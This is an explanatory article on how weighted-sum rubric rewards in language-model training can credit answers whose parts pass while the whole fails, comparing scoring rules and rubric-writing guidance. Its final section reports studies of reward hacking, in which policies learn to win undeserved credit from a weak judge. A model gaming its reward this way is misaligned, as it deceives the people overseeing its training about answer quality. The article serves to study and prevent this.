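# How separately scored rubric criteria can reward answers whose parts pass and whose whole fails

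## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what a sum leaves out

In language model training, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet. A formula, usually a weighted sum, then turns the marks into a single number, the reward, and training changes the model being trained so that it writes high-reward answers more often. A sum is easy to compute and read, but it doesn't account for how the criteria relate to each other. An answer can therefore earn most, and sometimes all, of its points and still be wrong, misleading or useless as a whole.

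### From human preferences to checklists

A language model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant during post-training, where the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers.

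A reward model returns one number and no reasons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models also overfit to things like answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a short program that compares a result with the known one or runs code against tests. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning models. It can't be used for a treatment plan or a short story because, as Wolfe notes, it works only where a program can check the outcome cleanly.

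Rubrics are an attempt to provide something close to a check for such tasks. Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets, one in medicine and one in science, with about 20,000 prompts each. A language model used a reference answer to write criteria specific to each prompt, about seven or eight on average. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid correction is itself a risk. The rubric has seven criteria. Applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq are Essential. Explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the arithmetic and using the patient's data are Important. Interpreting one of the blood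 values is Optional, and the Pitfall is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection.

### Comparing several answers to one prompt

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model under training is the policy. Gunjal and colleagues train theirs with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and so does most of the work that followed. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in their experiments. The judge's marks give each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

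$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Other terms limit how far one update can move the policy.

In this procedure, only differences in reward within the group matter, so adding 0.2 to every reward changes nothing, and the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all receive the same reward. Lambert also explains that every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer gets its reward from five good paragraphs and contains a sixth that ruins it, the update makes all six more likely.

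### Three ways to turn marks into a reward

Let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_j$ be the weight. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

The division keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. This is additive scoring, which they call explicit aggregation. Some rubrics also contain penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in clinical consultation, gives penalties negative weights and clips the total to between 0 and 1. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give an answer credit for each penalty it avoids. Apart from the clipping, each mark changes the reward by a fixed amount in all these formulas.

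For training, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, which they phrase so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. The seven weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. An answer that explains that the first dose must be partial, then recommends 400 mEq, and does everything else right misses one Essential criterion and earns 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. Yet the instructions for writing these rubrics define an Essential item as one without which the answer is invalid. In the sum, missing an Essential item only loses somewhat more points than missing any other.

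In whole-list scoring, the judge decides how to combine the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. They give the judge the prompt, the answer and all the criteria together, and instruct it to consider them holistically. The judge returns one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Because the judge sees all the criteria at once, it can take relations between them into account, but it may not, and nobody can tell from the rating whether it did.

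All-must-hold scoring keeps a formula but changes what earns credit. The designer sorts the criteria into groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. With $I_k$ for the criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ for their combined weight,

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in I_k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method that divides the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups and multiplies the marks within each group. A group scores 1 if all its marks are 1, and otherwise 0. The method then adds the group scores, so points from one group can still make up for the failure of another.

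*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule. If an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, the whole reward is zero; otherwise, the weighted sum applies. Under this rule, the recommendation of 400 mEq would receive zero reward.

### A longitude without a latitude

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) includes a guideline for rubric writers that limits each criterion to one requirement. An exception to that rule gives the clearest example of what a sum cannot do. A prompt asks for the coordinates of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo to two decimal places, and the right answer is 139.75° E and 35.69° N. Someone who wants to find the palace needs both numbers, since, in the guideline's words, "a longitude is not very helpful without a latitude".

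Suppose a rubric has one criterion for each number. Let $x$ be the mark for the longitude and $y$ the mark for the latitude. The worth of the answer should be 1 if both marks are 1, and 0 in the three other cases. An additive reward has the form

$$r(x,y) = b + w_1 x + w_2 y$$

where $b$ is an optional constant. An answer with neither number must earn 0, so $b = 0$. An answer with only the longitude must earn 0, so $w_1 = 0$. An answer with only the latitude must earn 0, so $w_2 = 0$. But then an answer with both numbers also earns 0, where it should earn 1. No pair of weights works.

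Any weighted sum has this problem, because getting the longitude right raises the reward by $w_1$ whether or not the latitude is right. The example requires a gain of 0 when the latitude is wrong and 1 when it is right, and $w_1$ cannot equal both. Tuning the weights doesn't help. Under the normalised formula $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so reducing the reward for an answer with only the longitude right increases the reward for one with only the latitude right.

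The rubric's writer can restore the relation between the two criteria, but has to do it explicitly. The writer can merge them into one criterion, multiply their marks, or give a reward only when the sum reaches its maximum. The last two are equivalent, and both are all-must-hold scoring. More generally, any scoring rule over yes-or-no marks is a weighted sum of the single marks and of products of marks. The seven criteria of the bicarbonate rubric give 7 single marks and 120 possible products, and additive scoring sets the weights of all 120 products to zero. Most of those products probably deserve no weight, but someone has to know which ones do.

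GRPO turns the error into a push in the wrong direction. Say the policy writes four answers about the palace: one gives both coordinates, one gives only the longitude, and two give nothing correct. With equal weights, the rewards and advantages are these:

| Answer | Additive reward | Advantage | All-must-hold reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Only the longitude correct | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
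| Neither correct | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Neither correct | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |

When the reward is the sum of the criterion scores, the update makes the useless half-answer more likely, even though the same group contains a fully correct answer. If an answer must meet every criterion to earn any reward, the update makes the half-answer less likely, along with the other answers that fail a criterion.

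The half-credit can help, though, when no answer in the group is correct. If the best attempt gives only the longitude, all-must-hold scoring gives every answer zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The sum still rewards that attempt above the others, and a policy that has learned the longitude may be nearer to learning the pair. Whether partial credit leads the policy to the full answer or leaves it producing half depends on how hard the missing piece is.

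*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the difference in terms of incentives. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the policy gets the longitude and the latitude right, and assume for simplicity that they are independent. The expected reward is $(p_1 + p_2)/2$ under the sum and $p_1 p_2$ under all-must-hold scoring. If the policy gets the latitude right one time in ten, raising $p_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 to the expected reward under the sum but only 0.01 under all-must-hold scoring. If it gets the latitude right nine times in ten, the same improvement still adds 0.05 under the sum but adds 0.09 under all-must-hold scoring. The sum therefore rewards improving one part of an answer that is probably wrong elsewhere as much as it rewards finishing a nearly complete answer.

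### Kinds of dependency

A dependency exists when the value of meeting one criterion depends on other criteria, or on how the parts of the answer fit together. This is different from correlation. Marks on different criteria tend to rise and fall together because good answers are often good in several ways. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates that a single quality score per answer accounts for 73 to 85 percent of the information that pairs of marks carry about each other. That correlation has no bearing on the palace example, where a policy could get longitudes and latitudes right independently of each other, and each would still be worthless without the other.

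Six kinds cover most cases:

| Kind | What it means | Example | Can an answer with full marks be invalid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint requirement | Several criteria have worth only together | Longitude and latitude | No |
| Prerequisite | One criterion has worth only if another holds | Credit for using evidence, if the evidence is true | No |
| Conditional applicability | A criterion counts only in some situations | A caveat about medical uncertainty, if the answer gives clinical advice | Usually not, but a valid answer may miss full marks |
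| Mutual exclusion | Either of two things is fine, both together are not | An itinerary with one traveller on the 9:00 train and on the 9:00 flight | Yes |
| Order | The worth depends on what comes first | Switching off the power and opening the fuse box | Yes |
| Consistency between parts | Each part is fine, but the parts contradict each other | A summary and a table with different sales figures | Yes |

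A prerequisite, unlike a joint requirement, applies in only one direction. True evidence has some value even if the answer uses it poorly, but skilful use of false evidence has little or no value. *Interlock* (2026) applies this by multiplying each criterion's mark by the credit of the criteria it depends on. If the evidence is false, the criterion for using it earns zero, whatever mark the judge gave it.

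*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the source of both the evidence and medical caveat examples, and calls conditional applicability "activation". Criteria that apply only conditionally can cause problems both as penalties and as rewards. A penalty for a missing caveat can lower the score of an answer that gave no clinical advice and so needed no caveat. If the caveat earns points instead, the reward encourages the policy to add it to every answer.

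### When the top score itself is wrong

The last column of the table divides the dependencies by how much harm a sum can do. With a joint requirement or a prerequisite, an answer that meets every criterion is valid. For example, an answer that gets both of the palace's coordinates right gives the user exactly what they asked for. The sum gives the wrong reward only to imperfect answers, so a policy that reached full marks on every prompt would need no correction.

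That is only partly reassuring, because almost all the answers seen in training are imperfect. Gunjal and colleagues tested variants of their method on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and the policies trained on prompt-specific rubrics scored between 31 and 39 percent. At that level, what the policy learns depends on which third of the points it can get most easily. If the important criterion is hard and the others are easy, the sum rewards compensation, which means making up for the missed criterion with points from the others. Compensation is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what it was meant to measure.

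When a good answer depends on mutual exclusion, order or consistency among its parts, an answer can earn the top score and still fail its purpose. Such an answer is locally valid but globally invalid, because each part passes its own check while the whole fails. More training or a more capable policy does not fix this, since the reward does not distinguish the invalid answer from a good one.

Mutual exclusion is the easiest of these to show with numbers. Suppose the rubric for the itinerary has one criterion for the train and one for the flight, because either would be a good choice. The itinerary should score 1 with exactly one of them and 0 with both or neither. But any sum with positive weights gives the highest score to an itinerary with both. All-must-hold scoring is worse, because only the impossible itinerary earns anything. The marks contain the information needed to catch the error,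 and a rule that rewards exactly one of the two would work, but someone has to notice that the criteria are alternatives.

Separate marks for each part of an answer don't show whether the parts are in the right order or consistent with each other. Suppose two sets of instructions for replacing a fuse both tell the reader to switch off the power and open the fuse box, but one gives the steps in the wrong order. A judge who checks for each step separately gives both texts the same marks. Any formula that uses only those marks, whether a sum, a product or something more complex, then gives both texts the same reward, however it weights or groups the marks. Rewarding them differently requires checking the relation between the steps directly.

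A rubric can include the criterion "Tells the reader to switch off the power before opening the fuse box", and the dangerous text then no longer gets full marks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the language model that writes its rubrics that a rubric must not be a mere checklist of whether the answer mentions A or B. Some criteria should test whether earlier and later parts connect and whether the intermediate links support the final result. The same instructions require each criterion to add independent information to the total score, which suits a sum but is a little hard to reconcile with criteria about how parts of the answer fit together.

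It can also be a judge that is asked a wider question, as in whole-list scoring. All-must-hold scoring may partly do this too, depending on how the designer builds it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge reads one description of the whole group and returns one verdict instead of multiplying separate marks, so it could catch a clash that a product would miss.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

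Two other reasons an answer scores too high are easy to confuse with a lost dependency. The judge may be wrong about a criterion, for instance by accepting 139.57 as the palace's longitude. Or the rubric may be missing a criterion. If none covers the city, an answer that also says the palace is in Kyoto loses no points for the false statement.

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these sources. To find judge errors, they compare the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models, using the same answers and rubric. Such errors are common with a small judge. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17 percent of the marks, compared with 8 percent for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. To find faults in the rubric, they compare strong judges that use it with strong judges that see no rubric. If the judges with the rubric prefer one answer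 and those without it prefer the other, the rubric is missing something.

That comparison does not show what is missing, because a lost dependency between criteria would look the same as a missing criterion about Kyoto. We can tell the two apart by imagining a rubric with a perfect judge and a criterion for every separate fact that matters. The perfect judge would not make the mistake about 139.57, and the added criteria would make the false claim about Kyoto lose points. But a longitude given alone would still earn half marks, and fuse instructions in the wrong order would still earn full marks. Lv and colleagues likewise say that the errors they study can arise even when each mark is reasonable on its own.

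The line between this problem and missing criteria is not sharp, because a relation between parts can always be written as another criterion, and its absence then looks like an ordinary gap in the list. But this kind of gap is harder to find. A rubric writer who goes through the prompt requirement by requirement will probably think of the city, but may more easily overlook the order of two steps, because it belongs to neither step. The judge may not be able to catch the omission either. In the set-up of Tkachenko and colleagues, it sees the answer and one criterion at a time, without the prompt.

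## Why rubric writers split requirements, and when they are told not to

Most published guidance on rubrics includes some version of the rule that each criterion should test one requirement, which Tkachenko and colleagues relax for the palace's coordinates. There are good reasons for the rule, even for tasks whose parts depend on each other.

### The case for one requirement per criterion

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a defective criterion, which awards ten points if a summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging. Two judges may agree that a summary is accurate, clear and rather dull, and still disagree about the score, because the criterion doesn't specify how many points to give a summary that meets four of the five requirements. Five separate criteria would limit the disagreement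 to whether the summary is engaging. Bundling requirements can also make judges too generous, since some give credit when an answer only half meets the criterion.

Splitting also allows partial credit. Tkachenko and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires an answer to include the Greek alphabet and state that it has 24 letters. An answer that gives the full alphabet but not the count fails the whole criterion, even though it meets half of it.

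Separate marks also show where an answer went wrong. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture, using criteria written by native speakers. If a model explains what an idiom means but not when people use it, separate marks show which part is missing, while a single rating of 5 out of 10 would not.

Splitting requirements helps training mainly by making answers differ in reward more often. Suppose a task has five requirements and the policy meets each with probability one half, independently. If a single criterion bundles all five, only one answer in 32 passes on average. In a group of 16 answers, the chance that all fail is $(31/32)^{16}$, or about 60 percent. The policy learns nothing from such a group. If the five requirements are scored separately, the 16 answers almost never all get the same total.

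Gunjal and colleagues have some evidence that explicit criteria help weak judges in particular. They asked judges of different sizes to score pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one deliberately made worse. A rubric improved every judge's accuracy, and the smallest judges gained most. But the judges read the whole list and returned one rating, so the result supports writing requirements out one by one but doesn't show whether to score them that way.

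### The rules as written

Gunjal and colleagues require "self-contained" criteria, meaning that a person or a model should be able to assess each one in isolation, "without requiring external context or domain-specific knowledge". Tkachenko and colleagues add that no criterion may refer to another, because shuffling the list would break the reference. Both rules suit a judge that sees one criterion at a time, but they leave the writer no direct way to say that one criterion counts only if another holds, except by rewriting it as a conditional.

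*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,147 answer pairs with human-written rubrics. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no items, and each item must contain exactly one constraint. The stated aim of the one-constraint rule is to prevent conflicts within an item and to let the judge verify each item independently.

Aich and colleagues list bundling, which they call "Non-Atomic", as one of nine ways a rubric can fail. They developed the list from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. A criterion has this defect if it combines requirements that a judge could score independently and has no rule for partial credit. They make no exception for requirements that are worthless on their own, so a strict reader would flag a criterion that asks for both coordinates. They do recognise prerequisites in their rule on redundancy, where they write that "Code compiles" and "passes tests"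 are not duplicates because each measures something distinct. That is a good reason to keep both criteria, but it does not settle whether code that fails its tests should keep its points for compiling.

The Saudi benchmark has the most ambitious version. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues want each criterion to test exactly one thing, so that an answer cannot be right and wrong under the same criterion. They also want the criteria to cover the whole correct answer without overlapping. The total should then reflect how much of the correct answer a model produced, without double counting. This is a sound measure of content, but an answer with half the content isn't necessarily half as useful to the person who asked.

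Of the 466 errors they recorded, counting both failed criteria and penalties, only 11.2 percent were hallucinations. The largest category, at 37.3 percent, was "ambiguous framing", which includes the wrong register and presentation that misleads without being false. The criteria drawn from the correct answer could not cover every such error, so the scorers also read each answer and wrote penalties for the errors it introduced. This is feasible for 124 answers, but one pass through 20,000 training prompts with 16 answers each produces 320,000.

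### What finer criteria gained, and what they cost

The most direct evidence for splitting comes from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They used two benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. One is a set of 350 answer pairs from JudgeBench, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The other is Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with about 10,000 human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

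Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better JudgeBench answer 55.6 percent of the time. With a rubric it had written from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9 percent, below chance. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, since two answers that meet the same criteria get the same total.

Their remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), starts with a rubric that a model writes after seeing the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too coarse and prompts the model for two narrower ones. One filter then discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and another discards criteria that overlap or conflict with existing ones. The cycle stops after the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4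 criteria to about 20.

| Rubric given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

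RRD beat the judge without a rubric in every column, but splitting was not the main reason accuracy recovered. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 30.4 points from the worst rubric to the best, and 23.9 of those points came from showing the rubric writer sample answers. Splitting and filtering together added 3.2 points, and adjusting the weights added another 3.3. In the other columns, splitting and filtering added between 2.3 and 6.5 points. The source of the samples also mattered a lot. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, RRD with equal weights reached only 57.4 percent, barely above the judge without a rubric.

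The weights deal with a problem that splitting makes worse, which is that narrow criteria often measure nearly the same thing. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that the judge picks the wrong answer. In a simplified case with $m$ equally weighted criteria, it is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

where $\mu$ measures how reliably each criterion favours the better answer, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. The factor $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ acts as an effective number of criteria. If the errors are uncorrelated, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises it from 7 to 20. If their correlation is 0.3, the same expansion raises it only from 2.5 to 3.0, and no number of further criteria can raise it above 3.3.

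RRD therefore sets the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criterion scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If three criteria have equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent of both, each of the correlated two gets about 0.75 times the weight of the third. Shen and colleagues compare this to a physician who doesn't treat two blood markers of inflammation as independent evidence.

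This corrects double counting, but the score is still a weighted sum, so an answer with only the palace's longitude earns points. The overlap filter might even block a criterion added to fix this, such as "gives both coordinates". Its instructions count a new criterion as overlapping if it is a strict superset of an existing one, and "gives both coordinates" is a superset of "gives the longitude".

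An example from Shen and colleagues shows how splitting can damage a rubric. A user wants an email that sells website speed optimisation to online shops, as short as possible and focused on revenue. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and one against unrelated technical detail. After RRD, it had 30. An email could now earn points for an analogy, a case study, a free audit, specific dollar amounts, the steps of the service and the technologies behind it. A single criterion about concise language had replaced the word limit. Each addition might improve some email, but an email with all of them is not the short one the user asked for.

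Longer rubrics also reduce how much of the score an answer loses for each failure. Aich and colleagues examined 60 expert-written rubrics and had five expert personas, simulated by GPT-5.5, vote on which criteria were essential. On average, an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would still get 95 percent of the score. An answer would lose the same 5 percent by failing any one of 20 equally weighted criteria.

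RRD rubrics did improve trained models. Qwen3-4B scored 61.7 percent on HealthBench-Hard after training on RRD rubrics with adjusted weights, and 59.3 percent after training on ordinary rubrics written with sample answers. But HealthBench-Hard also divides points earned by points available, so its scores could easily fail to reflect the kind of damage seen in the email rubric.

Rubric writers can improve a rubric without adding criteria. Most of the human-written rubrics in RubricBench have four to six items, and Zhang and colleagues report that human-written rubrics have a 27 percent accuracy advantage over rubrics that models wrote for themselves. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend using no more criteria than necessary. In their experiment, a model trained on their rubrics did 4.5 percent better on HealthBench than one trained on RRD's.

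### When two requirements may share a criterion

Tkachenko and colleagues include an exception in their guideline that lets a writer group requirements if the writer believes that "two different things need to be included for either to have any value". Their justification is that writers are the experts on their own task.

That expertise is necessary because whether two requirements belong together depends on the user's purpose, which the wording of the requirements doesn't reveal. The same guideline tells writers to split a criterion that gives the price-to-earnings multiples of AT&T and T-Mobile. This is right for a user who is collecting figures on both companies, since each multiple is useful alone, but a user who asked only which share is cheaper relative to earnings needs both multiples to get an answer. The judge can't tell these cases apart later, because in this set-up it isn't given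 the prompt.

To apply the exception, a writer has to know what the user will do with the answer, and compare the value of answers that meet both requirements, only the first, only the second, and neither. Merging the requirements is right if an answer that meets only one, whichever one it is, is worth no more than an answer that meets neither. If one part has some value alone, as true evidence does, a merged criterion gives no credit for that value. Even when merging is right, it removes partial credit that might have helped a weak policy learn.

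Tkachenko and colleagues also try to get the models that write their rubrics to make this judgement. In one prompt, they tell the model to treat "include the tradeoffs and a recommendation" as two requirements, but not to split "naturally-coupled obligations", such as showing all thinking and intermediate steps. In another, they tell the model to check whether an answer could pass a new criterion and still be wrong about the user's central question. If so, the model should drop the criterion or give it the lowest weight, 1, compared with 5 for a critical criterion. A criterion for the longitude alone would fail this test. So would many other single-requirement criteria, because an answer can usually get one part right and the main point wrong.

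Training a rubric generator to maximise a quality score would be a risky way to find the exceptions. Aich and colleagues merged random pairs of criteria in their 60 expert-written rubrics. This raised the average relevance of a criterion to the task's objectives by 1.5 standard deviations, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A generator rewarded for average relevance would therefore learn to merge everything. Because the pairs were random, the experiment is not evidence against merging two requirements that are each worthless without the other.

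### Criteria that check the relation itself

Merging two criteria is sometimes the wrong fix. When a question asks for tradeoffs and a recommendation, each deserves its own criterion, because a list of tradeoffs has some value without a recommendation. But an answer can list sensible tradeoffs and then recommend something that ignores them, so the rubric also needs a third criterion for whether the tradeoffs support the recommendation.

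The rubric-writing instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* give such criteria for different types of task. For mathematics and logic, they include whether later steps correctly use earlier results and whether the final answer agrees with the derivation. For explanations, a criterion might test whether the intermediate mechanism connects the starting conditions to the conclusion, and for decisions, whether the analysis supports the recommended plan. For fiction, at least half of the criteria should go beyond checking that an element is present, for instance by testing whether a conflict has a trigger, a response and later consequences.

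Relational criteria, which check how the parts of an answer fit together, work well for order and consistency because a judge can check both from the text of the answer, even if it sees only one criterion. But when criterion scores are summed, an answer that fails a relational criterion loses only that criterion's points. Suppose a rubric for replacing a fuse has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which covers the order of the steps. Instructions that put the steps in a dangerous order but pass the other nine criteria still score 0.9. If the other answers in the group average 0.7, training makes the dangerous instructions more likely.

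With joint requirements and mutual exclusion, the relational criterion has to replace the separate ones. If a rubric gives one point for the 9:00 train, one for the 9:00 flight, and one for booking exactly one of them, an itinerary with only the train earns two points, and so does the impossible itinerary with both. The third criterion works properly only if the writer deletes the first two. Similarly, a criterion for the pair of coordinates does not cancel the points for the longitude alone. For a prerequisite, the writer can keep the criterion for true evidence but must revise the one for using evidence to require that the evidence be true. Conditional applicability needs a criterion in conditional form. A rule that every criterion must test one thing discourages most of these changes.

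A relational criterion also can't cover a relation that its writer didn't foresee. Twenty criteria form 190 pairs, and a long answer contains many more than twenty statements, any two of which might contradict each other. A general criterion such as "no part contradicts another" would cover them all, but the judge would have to search the whole answer, and the instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* warn against vague global criteria. They suggest splitting coherence into separate checks for a trigger, intermediate support, a later continuation, and consistency with what came before. The first three can turn into presence checks again, which a story could pass even if its trigger and continuation have nothing to do with each other.

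Tkachenko and colleagues partly address the problem of foresight. In their method, one model writes the weakest plausible response that still meets every criterion in the draft rubric. A second model, which sees only the task and that response, lists the response's defects, and a third turns them into new criteria. The second model reads the response as a whole, so it can notice when the parts don't fit together. However, the first model has instructions to avoid blatant contradictions unless the rubric would clearly miss them, and the third splits broad defects into separate criteria unless their elements only make sense together.

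*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* supplements its relational criteria with a rating of the whole answer by a judge that sees no rubric, because separately scored criteria may miss interactions within an answer. On RewardBench v2, a benchmark for ranking answers, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the whole-answer rating alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. The whole-answer rating therefore caught something the rubrics missed, even though they were written with explicit instructions to check relations. Some of those misses may have been due to judge errors or ordinary missing criteria. The gain was much smaller in training, where adding the whole-answer rating to the rubric raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on three benchmarks from 47.2 to 47.8. The study did not compare rubrics with and without relational criteria, so how much those criteria contributed is unknown.

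## Medical and science answers that pass the rubric and read worse

A policy trains against the same rubrics for hundreds of steps, so it can learn to produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this in medicine and science in a May 2026 paper. They took their rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection with criteria written by language models, and used about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts for training. In each field, they trained their main policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They kept everything else the same, including the weighted sum.

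A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checks these judges' marks. The panel took no part in training, so the policy could not learn its weaknesses.

### How many of the new points are undeserved

Reward can rise because the answers improve or because the policy learns what the judge wrongly accepts. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at the points a policy has just gained. They compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart and call a criterion newly credited if the training judge rejected it at the earlier checkpoint and accepts it at the later one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject:

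$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If a policy gains ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end, most of the new points went to criteria that the answers didn't meet, according to the panel. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. With the weak judge in medicine, larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

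On HealthBench, used as an outside check, the medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 0.316 at step 450.

The panel is a less reliable check on the strong judge than on the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the 15 to 21 percent could therefore be the panel's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by planting known biases in the reward, so researchers know in advance what a policy could exploit. It reproduces reward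 hacking under those conditions too.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. Then they compute the log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric, and subtract the log-probability per token it assigns with the rubric. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it writes with it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's reward peaked, which makes it a useful signal for when to stop training.

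The comparison can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because the answers it uses were also written to satisfy the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even as the answers got worse in other ways.

### Compound criteria that pass on one part

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. GPT-5.4 described the structural reason for each in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. In the largest category, the missing conjunct (32.9 percent), the criterion requires two things and the judge accepts an answer with only one. In another 16.6 percent, the answer makes the main claim but lacks the reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion also requires. Lists with too few items add about 3 percent. In just over half of the cases, then, the judge gave full credit to an answer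 that met only part of the criterion.

One medical criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. A judge makes this kind of error if it passes an answer that states the comparison but omits the dilution.

This is a problem for the simplest repair of a joint requirement, which is to merge the two criteria. A criterion such as "gives both coordinates" relies on the judge to reject an answer that gives only one. If the judge accepts the longitude alone, the useless answer earns full marks, whereas two separate criteria, marked correctly, would give it half. If the judge accepts the half-answer with probability $q$, the merged criterion gives it an average score of $q$, so merging helps only if $q$ is below 0.5. Training also tends to raise $q$, because the policy learns to write the half-answers that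 the judge accepts.

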